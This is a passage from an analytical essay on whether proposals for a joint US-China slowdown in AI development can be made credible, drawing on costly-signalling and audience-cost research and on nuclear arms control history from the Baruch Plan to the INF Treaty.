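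Small sacrifices may do little to make an offer believable. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added instalment costs and reducible costs to the two kinds Fearon described, sunk costs and tied hands. Instalment costs fall due later whatever happens, like the upkeep of a military base. The sender pays reducible costs at once but can recover them by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs made it more credible than a free message when the cost was low.

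Whether an offer is believed also depends on the politics of the person receiving it. In *The Price of Peace* (2020), Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Sunde Rathbun report two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people most likely to change their minds after a costly signal were those who had needed reassurance least, so the signals drove opinions further apart.

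Bayes' rule alone would not produce that result. A hawk who gave an advocate only a 0.1 chance of being sincere should move to about 0.53 after the verified sacrifice in the example. But if the hawk decides that the sacrifice is probably a trick, and that an insincere advocate would make it with probability 0.4 instead of 0.05, the hawk moves only to 0.12 and feels reasonable. If Chinese officials are like the Americans in the survey, an American gesture that involved a sacrifice would help people such as Xue Lan, who already want to cooperate, and do little to persuade a *Global Times* editor. This is a guess, because nobody in the survey was Chinese or held high office.

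### What Anthropic did

Anthropic has paid for some of its positions, so Chinese readers have more to judge than its essays.

Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers is an instalment cost in Quek's sense, because the company loses revenue for as long as the ban lasts. The ban presumably also makes it harder for Chinese competitors to study Claude, which reduces the net cost. More importantly, an advocate who wanted only China to slow down would impose the same ban, and more willingly. The ban therefore gives a Chinese reader more reason to believe that Anthropic is hostile to the party, but no more reason to believe its offer of a joint slowdown.

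By contrast, the company's refusal to drop its two limits on military use of Claude, which it expected to cost it billions of dollars, suggests sincerity. Someone who wanted American dominance above all would probably have given the Pentagon what it asked for. If sincere advocates were, say, twice as likely to refuse, the reader's estimate of the probability that the company is sincere should rise from 0.3 to 0.46. Beijing was also not the intended audience, so the refusal is more like one of Jervis's indices than a performance for foreigners.

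Even so, 0.46 is probably too high. Defending the limits did not reduce Anthropic's lead over China, and a few months later its engineers were helping the National Security Agency. The refusal shows that Anthropic will accept losing money to keep a principle, but not whether it would also accept losing the race.

Anthropic's June call for the option of a pause gave readers little reason to believe it was sincere, because it promised little that anyone could check. Its release of two models five days later is little evidence either way, since a company would keep working until there was an agreement whether or not it was sincere.

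Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, which became public at the end of November, is the closest thing so far to the sacrifice in the example. In May, the company had put the American lead at only several months, so six weeks is not trivial. But a company could accept such a delay for ordinary commercial reasons, and in Kydd's model hostile players readily copy small first steps. Chinese readers also had only the company's word for it. An independent check would make the delay more convincing, though it might still be too small a sacrifice to count for much.

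Chinese offers should face the same test. A government that wanted the United States alone to slow down would also have offered talks on AI, as China's commerce ministry did in September. An American official with a prior of 0.3 should therefore have changed that estimate about as little as the Chinese reader did after a bare call. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for dangerous capabilities are better evidence, because they take researchers and chips that the lab could have used to make models stronger. But a country that wanted to overtake the United States would also need reliable models, so the tests are far from conclusive.

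### A company is not a state

In most of these theories, the person who sends the signal also decides what happens next. The leader in Fearon's theory can order the army to fight. Amodei can delay a model, but he can't lift export controls, sign a treaty or stop OpenAI from training its own.

Even a perfect signal of an advocate's sincerity is worth less if the US government may not go along with him. Suppose a verified sacrifice leads a Chinese official to believe, with probability 0.81, that Amodei sincerely wants both countries to slow down. If the official thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the US government would go along with a sincere Amodei, and that an insincere advocate would deliver nothing, the chance of getting a joint slowdown this way is only about 0.32. Hu Xijin argues that Washington will decide how to use any slowdown, which implies that 0.4 is far too high.

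If Anthropic stopped training while OpenAI and Google carried on, it would lose its lead over its American competitors, but the United States would keep most of its lead over China. Anthropic's sacrifice would prove Amodei's sincerity but would be only a small concession to Beijing. For China to gain much, all the leading American companies would have to stop, and the government would probably have to stop too.

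Companies can still affect how credible their government is. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* presents a model in which two leaders negotiate an agreement and private businesses prepare for it in advance. If competition forces the businesses to make expensive changes, a cooperative leader can reveal his intentions simply by stating them. If American laboratories cancelled data centre orders because they expected a joint slowdown, they might make a president's promise more credible in a similar way. AI stocks plunged after the September appeals, but investors can buy shares back the next day, while a cancelled data centre is much harder to revive.

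A Chinese official can also look at what the US government does, which in 2026 did not always match Amodei's positions. Washington moved to allow the H200 sales he opposed, and later cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models against the company's wishes. An official who relied on Amodei's essays to predict American policy would have expected too little access to American technology in the first case and too much in the second.

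## Do public words bind the people who speak them, in Washington and in Beijing?

A president who promises on television to defend an ally may lose votes if he then does nothing, and a rival who knows this has a reason to believe him. Political scientists call this loss of support at home an audience cost. If audience costs also apply to the dispute over AI, what Americans and Chinese say about each other in public could limit what they can later agree to, whether or not they meant it.

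### How a public threat ties a leader's hands

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a test of endurance. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate, and backing down does a leader more political damage at home the longer the public confrontation has lasted.

Suppose a war would do a leader 3 invented units of harm and backing down would do 1. The leader backs down. If a public threat adds an audience cost of 5, backing down does 6 units of harm, and the leader would rather fight. An opponent who can see the audience cost will take the threat seriously and may concede.

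A public threat can reveal how much a leader already cares about a dispute, since a leader who cared little would not risk the embarrassment of backing down. It can also lock in a leader who at first didn't care enough to fight. If both leaders lock themselves in before either learns how determined the other is, they can end up in a war that both would have avoided.

Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience, typically a democracy, is always less likely to back down. In his 1997 model, leaders did better on average by tying their hands before such an audience than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands made war more likely.

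A president who announced a joint pause in AI and then broke it might also lose support at home. But researchers have mostly studied threats of force, so applying their findings to AI is an extrapolation.

### Do voters punish empty threats?

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, tested for audience costs with experiments in opinion surveys. In the main experiment, more than a thousand American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out, and others that he threatened to drive the invaders back by force and then did nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat, and higher still if he had escalated further before backing down. People who disapproved tended to mention his inconsistency, lost credibility or incompetence.

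Some respondents may have disliked the threat itself, because the president who broke his word was also the only one who had threatened war. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger separated the two reactions in a 2016 experiment, which *Two Types of Audience Costs?* summarises, and found that people punish leaders both for making threats and for breaking their word. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) adds that survey respondents dislike inconsistent politicians on any subject. That weakens the experiments as evidence about foreign policy, but makes it more likely that people would also hold a chief executive's reversals against him.

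A survey tells respondents directly that a leader broke a threat, which news coverage may not do. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, therefore looked through real crises since 1945 for a case in which a public opposed using force, heard its leader threaten force anyway, and then punished the leader for not following through. They found no clear case.

Leaders seldom committed themselves to a specific response. They preferred to warn of "grave consequences" without saying when, where or over what they would act. When they did retreat, they could often point to changed circumstances. The Reagan administration backed away from a threat to Nicaragua after realising that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighters there. In a survey experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, audience costs fell sharply when the president could cite new information.

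Snyder and Borghard did find some audience costs where the public already wanted a hard line, but those cases are difficult to interpret. In 1898 Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, published his stern correspondence with France over Fashoda, on the Nile, which apparently made it harder for him to back down. But the public and several of his ministers were already demanding firmness. Their anger explains why he committed himself, and it probably would have stopped him from giving way even if he had published nothing.

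The historian Marc Trachtenberg came to a similar view in 2012 after studying great-power crises that involved a democracy and ended without war. His test, quoted in the course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, was whether the adversary understood why a democratic leader would find it hard to back down. He saw little sign that adversaries had reasoned this way, though critics consider his evidence on that point slim.

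Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who fear punishment avoid threats they can't carry out, so historians will rarely see the punishment even if the fear of it is real. Snyder and Borghard accept this up to a point, but note that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that historians can then observe the consequences. The survey and historical evidence are consistent if people somewhat dislike a leader backing down but care more about whether the policy was right.

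### Who can hold Chinese leaders to their word?

China's leaders face no competitive elections, so on Fearon's account they should find it harder to bind themselves with public statements. Jessica Weeks, an American political scientist, argued in 2008 that this underestimates many autocracies. Audience costs require a domestic group that can act together against the leader and dislikes backing down, and foreigners must be able to see that such a group exists. Senior party figures or generals can sometimes fill this role as well as voters can. In her statistical tests, democracies had no significant advantage over most autocracies in making threats believable. It is uncertain how well this describes China today, because Xi Jinping has concentrated power in his own hands and outsiders see little of elite politics.

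Another American scholar, Jessica Chen Weiss, studied street protests in China. A crowd that gathers to denounce foreigners may turn on the party, so Chinese leaders take a risk when they allow a protest, and they show foreigners that making a concession would be dangerous for the leadership. Preventing a protest suggests that they want to settle. Beijing allowed demonstrations in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but prevented them in 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter.

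There seem to have been no street protests against Anthropic, but online anger can work in a similar way to protests. *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling* (Chubb 2026) reconstructs China's 2012 standoff with the Philippines over Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea. A wave of online nationalism drew foreign attention to Beijing's threats and helped deter the Philippines from resisting. The government also visibly managed the outrage, which reassured foreigners that it would carry out the threats only under certain conditions.

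In 2019 Weiss and Allan Dafoe published two survey experiments on how Chinese citizens judged their government's handling of territorial and maritime disputes. One used an invented crisis and the other reminded people of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force, much as Americans had in Tomz's experiments. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government didn't act on. They also accepted restraint more readily when the government justified it by promising success later.

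In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) used a 2015 survey experiment about a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan to test several ways for leaders to make a retreat acceptable. Leaders could calm a hostile public by turning to economic sanctions instead of force, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country, accepting United Nations mediation, or pointing to the economic cost of war. But American military threats risked making the public more hostile and a retreat harder.

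### What a hostile press campaign does to Beijing's room

Most of what Chinese state media wrote about Anthropic in 2026 was bluster in Weiss and Dafoe's sense. The *Global Times* attacked Amodei's motives, and the commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures. Neither promised that China would never slow down. Such language may please readers, and officials can drop it without breaking their word.

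Events so far support this. State media had been attacking Anthropic since May, yet in September Beijing and Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In *When and How China De-escalates in Crises*, Tønnesson (2023) reviewed three decades of crises in the South China Sea and elsewhere and argued that China tends to back down amid heavy rhetoric when it risks a major conflict.

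The choice of target also leaves Beijing some room. An agreement with the US government would not look like surrender to a company in San Francisco, unless the terms closely resembled Amodei's plan. Quek and Johnston's results suggest that a Chinese leader might present a slowdown as, for instance, a response to a United Nations appeal or a way to protect the economy. A leader who accepted a slowdown because the United States had cut off China's chips would have a harder time defending it. The comparison is loose, since the study concerned military threats in an island dispute rather than export controls and AI training.

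*A Preference for War* (Trager 2024) gives another reason to expect trouble with an agreement reached under pressure. When a foreign leader uses belligerent language, compromise looks imposed, and refusing it becomes more appealing at home. People also care about fairness, so a leader's popularity is sometimes highest when the two sides split a disputed good equally. Amodei's plan would leave the United States ahead, which few Chinese would consider an equal split.

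Beijing often tells foreigners that popular nationalism limits its options, as Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* observes, although the party has extensive means of controlling opinion. An American negotiator should treat that claim with some caution, since a government might also make it to get better terms. *Harnessing the Masses*, a dissertation on Chinese opinion in international conflicts, warns against dismissing the claim entirely. It finds that citizens make their own calculations about a conflict, and that their support for a hard line can fade.

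AI safety is probably easier for Beijing to negotiate over than territory. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) quotes Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA, who says that ordinary Chinese people are very positive about AI and seldom discuss threats to humanity. George Chen of The Asia Group, another consultancy, says most of them consider AI safety the government's job. That gives officials room to negotiate. But many Chinese see the proposed slowdown as an American attempt to get ahead, and months of hostile articles must have strengthened that suspicion. The campaign probably makes a mutual slowdown slightly harder to explain to the public, and much harder if the chip controls stay in place.

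### "The Chinese won't pause"

In Washington, officials used the fear of a Chinese lead as a reason not to slow down. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, led the American side of the AI talks. In June he said the "biggest risk" for America on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that on 8 September he told an event hosted by the news site Breitbart that "there is no day after tomorrow" if Beijing won. The Center for American Progress quoted him ruling out a pause the same day: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

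Amodei published his essay four days later, and on 13 September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and President Trump answered him in similar terms. Johnson told CNN that "we cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us", according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). He wanted company leaders to meet with politicians and work out a balance instead. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Trump said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins".

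Amodei agrees with them that a Chinese lead would be very dangerous. He concludes that chip controls can extend the American lead enough to use some of it for safety work, while Johnson concludes that slowing down would give up that lead. A listener who already fears China will find Johnson's argument easier to accept, because Amodei also has to show that the controls work, that the lead will last and that the laboratories will use the time well. An advocate who has spent years warning about a Chinese lead can hardly reply that such a lead wouldn't matter much.

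There is little sign, though, that officials got the premise from Amodei. Bessent was using it in June, and he rejected a pause before Amodei asked for a slowdown. As with Salisbury in 1898, the hard line came first. Advocates may have made the fear of China more respectable in technology circles, but Trump and Johnson would probably have used the same argument even if Amodei had left China out of his essay.

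The officials' own words did not bind them very tightly either. Eight days after saying a pause was impossible, Bessent was open to discussing shared risks with China, as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*. By November he described a dialogue in which the two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models and communicate about serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development.

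Bessent had not broken his word, because talking to China is not the same as pausing. He had also left himself room to change course. As the Center for American Progress pointed out, he rejected a pause on the assumption that China would not cooperate, so a Chinese offer might change his position, though it might not. This is the kind of loophole Snyder and Borghard describe. Trump held himself to his words even less. On 13 September he said that "we can put guardrails", and the next day he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president.

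### The people a company head answers to

Amodei is not elected, but investors, employees and government officials can all penalize him for what he says. Investors could lose money in a slowdown, but they have less reason to object if he softens on China. They also do not seem to punish inconsistency about safety severely. They still invested heavily in Anthropic in May, after it had dropped its flagship safety pledge.

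Employees probably care more. Some who signed the July letter asking for international coordination would presumably welcome an agreement with Beijing. They would have more reason to leave over a broken safety promise than over a changed position on chips.

Officials can do the most damage, as when Anthropic lost its federal contracts in February. If Amodei supported a treaty that relaxed export controls, some in Washington would accuse him of helping an adversary, but they would do so even if he had never written about China. They would be punishing him for the policy rather than for changing his position, and Snyder and Borghard distinguish that kind of punishment from audience costs.

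His past statements still matter because opponents of a deal could quote them. They could use his September warning about a Chinese lead against terms that helped Chinese laboratories catch up, such as relief from chip controls, which is what Beijing is most likely to ask for. A verified freeze that kept the controls would not contradict anything he has written about China, and in December he supported a freeze that included China. His words leave him free to back an agreement, but they make it harder for him to back one that China has much reason to sign.

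Public words don't make it impossible to change position. Between January and September he changed his mind about a joint slowdown, which some critics found suspicious, but it seems to have done him little harm. He explained the reversal by new information, as presidents could in Levendusky and Horowitz's experiment. If inspectors one day found a reliable way to check Chinese data centres, he could explain a change of position on chips in the same way.

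### Does a hawkish record help to sell a deal?

A defender of Amodei's approach would say that his record on China is an asset at home. Sceptics may listen when a known hawk calls an agreement with Beijing safe, because he did not want to reach that conclusion. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested this idea about presidents in survey experiments with Americans, published in 2019. Respondents had more confidence in a policy of reconciliation with an enemy when a hawk pursued it than when a dove did, and hawks kept their advantage even when the attempt failed.

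In May, Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead in AI, and that Beijing was willing to discuss guardrails because of that lead, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He is well placed to present the talks as a result of American strength, and few people will suspect him of being soft on China.

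Amodei's reception in September was less encouraging, even though he wanted stricter chip controls than the White House did. Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, while Huang was speaking on stage, and told the audience that "whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the laboratories to slow down if they wished but to stop pretending that they needed permission or that their motives were purely altruistic.

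This is a poor test of the hawk's advantage, because Amodei had been at odds with the administration since February, and an advocate with no record on China might have received an even colder reply. Unlike a president, Amodei can only recommend an agreement, not sign one. His recommendation would carry the most weight if it supported something people expect him to oppose. Few people would be surprised if he endorsed a slowdown, but even officials who distrust Beijing might take notice if he said that some chip controls were no longer necessary. So far he has used his reputation as a hawk only to ask for more restrictions.

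### Which parts of the theory carry over

Advocates make two very different kinds of public statement about restraint, and the theory fits one of them much better.

| What audience costs require | A president who threatens force | An advocate who demands chip controls | An advocate who promises restraint by his own company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker decides what happens next | Yes | No, Washington does | Yes |
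| Observers can tell if the speaker breaks his word | Only if the threat is specific | There is no promise to break | Only if the promise is specific and open to inspection |
| Someone at home would punish inconsistency | Voters, to some extent | Few people; officials would mostly punish softness on China | Employees, perhaps also customers |
| The rival can see that risk | Often doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful, unless outsiders report on the company |

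People probably dislike inconsistency in company heads too. But the lock-in that Fearon described does not apply to their demands on government, because an advocate who asks for chip controls has made no threat that he could later fail to carry out. A company's promise about its own conduct is closer to what Fearon described, and two chief executives made such promises in September.

Amodei said that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators to report incidents and track its safety practices, whatever other laboratories did. Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not go public before 2027 because of safety concerns. Altman's promise is easier to check because no company can list its shares in secret, but he might also have had business reasons to wait. Amodei's promise would matter more to Beijing if the evaluators could publish what they found, because then foreigners would also learn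 of a breach.

On 29 September company heads signed a joint document at the White House on the safe development of what the administration calls "super intelligence". House Speaker Mike Johnson described its commitments as voluntary, with "robust internal controls" and internal and external review (*Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026). A company that openly ignored them would embarrass itself in front of a president who can hurt it, but the wording is so general that people could easily disagree about whether a company had ignored them. In the same remarks Johnson stressed the necessity of "maintaining our edge over China".

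Chinese officials may also find it hard to tell whose promises matter. Snyder and Borghard note people tend to see a rival country as more united than it is, and to attribute its actions to its character instead of its circumstances. Amodei, Johnson and Bessent disagreed about whether to slow down, but all three warned of a Chinese lead. An official in Beijing could easily take their shared warning for a single American policy, and pay little attention to what one company had promised to do on its own.

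## What does the history of arms control show about proposals from the side that is ahead?

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put all atomic energy under international control. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the offer to a new United Nations commission, began by telling delegates they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", according to the text in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). His terms would have let the United States keep its bombs until everyone else had accepted the controls. Amodei's plan also combines a warning of shared danger with terms that preserve an American lead.

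### The Baruch Plan

The Americans who first argued for international control of atomic energy did not expect their monopoly to last. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime research, expected in September 1944 that another country could catch up with the United States and Britain within three or four years. They thought that only agreements against secret research and surprise attack could protect the country from the arms race that would follow. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer did the most to turn this idea into a government plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, so a country that built its own plant would reveal that it was breaking the agreement. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the report relied on openness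 and Soviet cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

Baruch's version added penalties for cheating that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape. Under it, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only once the controls were working. A forum post from June 2026, *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, calls this American commitment a "pinky promise".

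The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the opposite order. On 19 June he proposed banning atomic weapons at once, destroying existing bombs within three months, and working out the controls later. On 24 July he rejected the American plan. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which is sympathetic to Moscow, stresses that the new authority would have decided by majority vote and that the United States could count on the majority. The day after Gromyko's refusal, American forces exploded an atomic bomb underwater at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, which seemed to confirm Moscow's fear of being outvoted. Negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

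The terms gave Stalin a good reason to refuse, but he might have refused better ones. He had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think a deal was possible or even desirable. The campaign group ControlAI draws a different lesson in *Cold War to Code War*, that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would be good for humanity. This probably played a part too, since Stalin did not want inspectors travelling around the Soviet Union.

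The case counts against Aschenbrenner's view that a large lead makes the other side negotiate. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs, and its leaders decided to catch up, rightly believing they could. Amodei could reply that AI will move too fast for China to do the same, but this would affect Chinese officials' choice only if they believed it.

### China calls the treaties a fraud, then joins one

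China's own experience of such offers began in 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union had been trying to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many inspections a year were needed to tell earthquakes from bomb tests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three, and Washington wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The two countries and Britain settled for a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, where inspectors would have been needed most.

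Countries that had already run hundreds of nuclear tests could accept the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, which allowed only underground tests, but China was still about a year from its first test. Its government called the treaty "a big fraud" and proposed a world conference to ban and destroy all nuclear weapons instead. This was propaganda, but Beijing had reason to be suspicious. President Kennedy had told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would help stop China from getting the bomb, or tolerate American action to stop it. Khrushchev showed no interest. China exploded a bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964 and has never signed the treaty.

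Beijing also denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which it saw as a plot to preserve the superpowers' monopoly. The treaty allows nuclear weapons only to countries that had exploded one before 1967. China qualified and would have been one of five lawful nuclear powers under the treaty, but it stayed out for 24 years.

A treaty can make the world safer and still favour the countries that wrote it. Some Western writers now accept part of the Chinese criticism. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that Washington and Moscow used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. Petrovics (2026) even gives this as a reason to keep the system, writing that it "has safeguarded the superpowers' dominance for decades".

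By the time China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992, its position had changed, although the treaty's basic bargain had not. China had a working nuclear arsenal, which the treaty let it keep. It had taken its seat at the United Nations in 1971, joined the disarmament talks in Geneva in 1980 and entered the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, its leaders needed to repair their reputation abroad. In 1991 France announced that it would join the treaty, which would have left China as the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty still outside it.

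Iain Johnston, who co-wrote the study of whether Chinese leaders can back down, thinks interests alone don't explain what China did next. His 2008 book *Social States* examines the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which China signed in 1996. China had run 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a permanent halt to testing would make it harder for China to modernise a much smaller arsenal. Johnston found little sign that anyone had rewarded China for accepting this. He argues that its diplomats had come to care about their standing among the other countries negotiating and didn't want to be blamed for wrecking a popular treaty. Years of negotiations had also produced a community of Chinese arms control specialists who could argue for restraint at home.

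It is hard to tell whether China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to protect its reputation or because signing served its interests. It kept testing until two months before it signed, and it won a rule that made inspections harder to approve. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty. Still, China was behind and accepted a limit that hurt it more than the United States, which is roughly what Amodei would like it to do again on AI.

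The pressure Johnston describes would be difficult to repeat in Amodei's coalition, which would exclude China unless it changed how it governs. Disapproval works on governments that want the approval of the other participants. The Toda Peace Institute points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections were meant for rivals as well as friends. However, the treaty's 2026 review conference ended without agreement.

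Beijing's early denunciations were not final, so the angry articles of September 2026 may not be either. The timing is less encouraging, because China accepted limits on nuclear weapons only after it had built them. It still refuses to join the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are much larger than its own, in capping them. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists American concern about China's nuclear build-up among the reasons New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

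### From a rejected freeze to SALT

The closest parallel to Amodei's plan may be President Lyndon Johnson's proposal in January 1964 that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze the number and quality of their long-range nuclear bombers and missiles, with inspections. The United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, which declined the offer and built more. By November 1969, when the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki, the Soviet Union had roughly as many land-based missiles as the United States, and within three years the two countries had signed a freeze.

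Chris McGuire worked on Russian arms control under Trump and on Chinese AI policy under Biden. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, he argues that every bilateral agreement on strategic arms came either when the two countries were at overall parity or after one had decided that it could not win.

| Agreement | Terms | Balance, in McGuire's account |
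|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban (1963), Threshold Test Ban (1974) | The same limits on tests for both | Both had already tested a great deal |
| SALT I (1972) | Froze missile numbers but not warheads per missile | More Soviet missiles; an American edge in warheads |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | The same caps on missile defences | Better American technology; more Soviet defences in place |
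| SALT II (1979), START (1991), New START (2010) | Equal caps on missiles and bombers | Parity |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Eliminated ground-launched intermediate-range missiles | A large Soviet lead in these missiles, but Moscow could no longer afford the wider race |

The 1963 treaty fits this account badly. That year the United States had about 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. They could agree because the treaty did not limit what either could build. Unequal rivals have also agreed to keep weapons from others, as these two did in 1968. Amodei seems to see room for a similar agreement. Shultz quotes him telling CBS News that the United States and China could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make weapons for bioterrorism, because "even the Chinese don't want that". A joint slowdown is a far larger request because it would limit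 what the two countries are competing over.

SALT does support Amodei in one respect. The two governments were open enemies, but neither hostile words nor hostile acts prevented a deal that both leaders wanted. In May 1972 President Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships unloaded supplies. Two weeks later the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev received him in Moscow to sign the agreements.

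Arms control also did not require pure motives from either side. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes recent scholarship arguing that Washington used SALT far more competitively than older accounts suggest, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) warns that governments often pursue their own advantage in such talks "all in the name of peace". If a Chinese analyst shows that Amodei wants to help the United States win, that therefore does not show that an agreement would be bad for China, because that depends on the agreement's terms.

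In SALT, the United States had the better missile defence technology but made a valuable concession by accepting the same tight limits as the Soviet Union. McGuire adds that Washington expected Moscow to overwhelm any defence with cheap missiles, so the United States gave up less than it might seem. Amodei has offered nothing comparable, because he wants to keep the chip controls during and after any talks. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, comes closer to the SALT approach. He believes China will never accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place, and he would use the threat of throttling to bargain for a mutual one.

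### Did weakness bring Gorbachev to the table?

McGuire estimates that American laboratories are six months to a year ahead and that China still believes it can overtake them. He therefore wants Washington to convince Beijing otherwise before negotiating. Anthropic's texts make the same lead-first argument, but without a historical example. McGuire's example is the 1987 treaty, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships and aircraft, where the Americans were well ahead. McGuire argues that Mikhail Gorbachev accepted these terms because he had concluded that his country could not afford to continue, particularly as American missile defences and precision weapons improved.

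Economic weakness surely mattered, but in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that Soviet thinking about missile defence did too. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev refused any deal unless President Reagan confined his planned missile shield to the laboratory. Soviet scientists, some of whom had spent years discussing the shield with its American critics, argued that Moscow could defeat it cheaply and need not fear it. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped his condition, and the treaty followed. If Evangelista is right, Gorbachev signed partly because he had become less afraid of American technology, which is nearly the opposite of McGuire's lesson.

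The treaty also removed American missiles in West Germany that could hit Soviet targets within minutes, which Moscow badly wanted. Gorbachev was more willing than his predecessors to believe that the West would not exploit his concessions. Chinese officials are unlikely to see him as an example to follow, since they often cite the Soviet collapse as a warning.

Waiting for China to give up is also risky. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that an overwhelming American lead could give Beijing a reason to act before the lead became permanent. The Soviet Union of 1987 could accept falling behind in part because it had thousands of warheads to deter an attack. China also has nuclear weapons, but it might doubt that they would still protect it from a country with far superior AI.

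### Who can make peace, and with whom?

Nixon built his career on fighting communism, then signed SALT I and opened relations with China. In their 2019 experiments, Mattes and Weeks randomly varied whether an imaginary president was a hawk or a dove and whether he made a conciliatory move. They found that Americans trust a hawk more than a dove to reconcile with an enemy. Respondents tended to see a hawk who reached out as a moderate, but doves got no such benefit because people expected them to reach out whatever the circumstances.

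Another study suggests why politicians often attach hard measures to agreements. In 2018 the political scientists Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argued that presidents may have to spend more on defence elsewhere to get arms control approved, and that this "ratification premium" is higher for doves than for hawks. To win Republican votes for New START in 2010, for example, President Obama promised more than $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26.

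A defender of Amodei could reasonably argue from this that Washington might demand chip controls in return for a joint slowdown, and that he is only being realistic in including them. But the studies test whether a leader's own country will approve an agreement, not whether the rival will trust it. Obama's extra spending went to American laboratories and did not affect Russia's missiles, whereas chip controls take something from the country that would have to sign the deal. Including them can therefore make Beijing less willing to agree, even if it helps win approval in Washington.

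### Scientists who talked across the divide

Experts sometimes got further than their governments because they had less to defend. In 1957 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons, and they continued to meet under that name. In 1962 American and Soviet participants proposed using sealed automatic instruments to detect underground tests, so that fewer inspectors would need to enter Soviet territory. Khrushchev took up the idea in the test ban talks. Private conversations with Americans also led him to believe that the US government would accept three inspections a year, and he felt cheated when it asked for more. Informal contacts can therefore create false hopes as well as trust.

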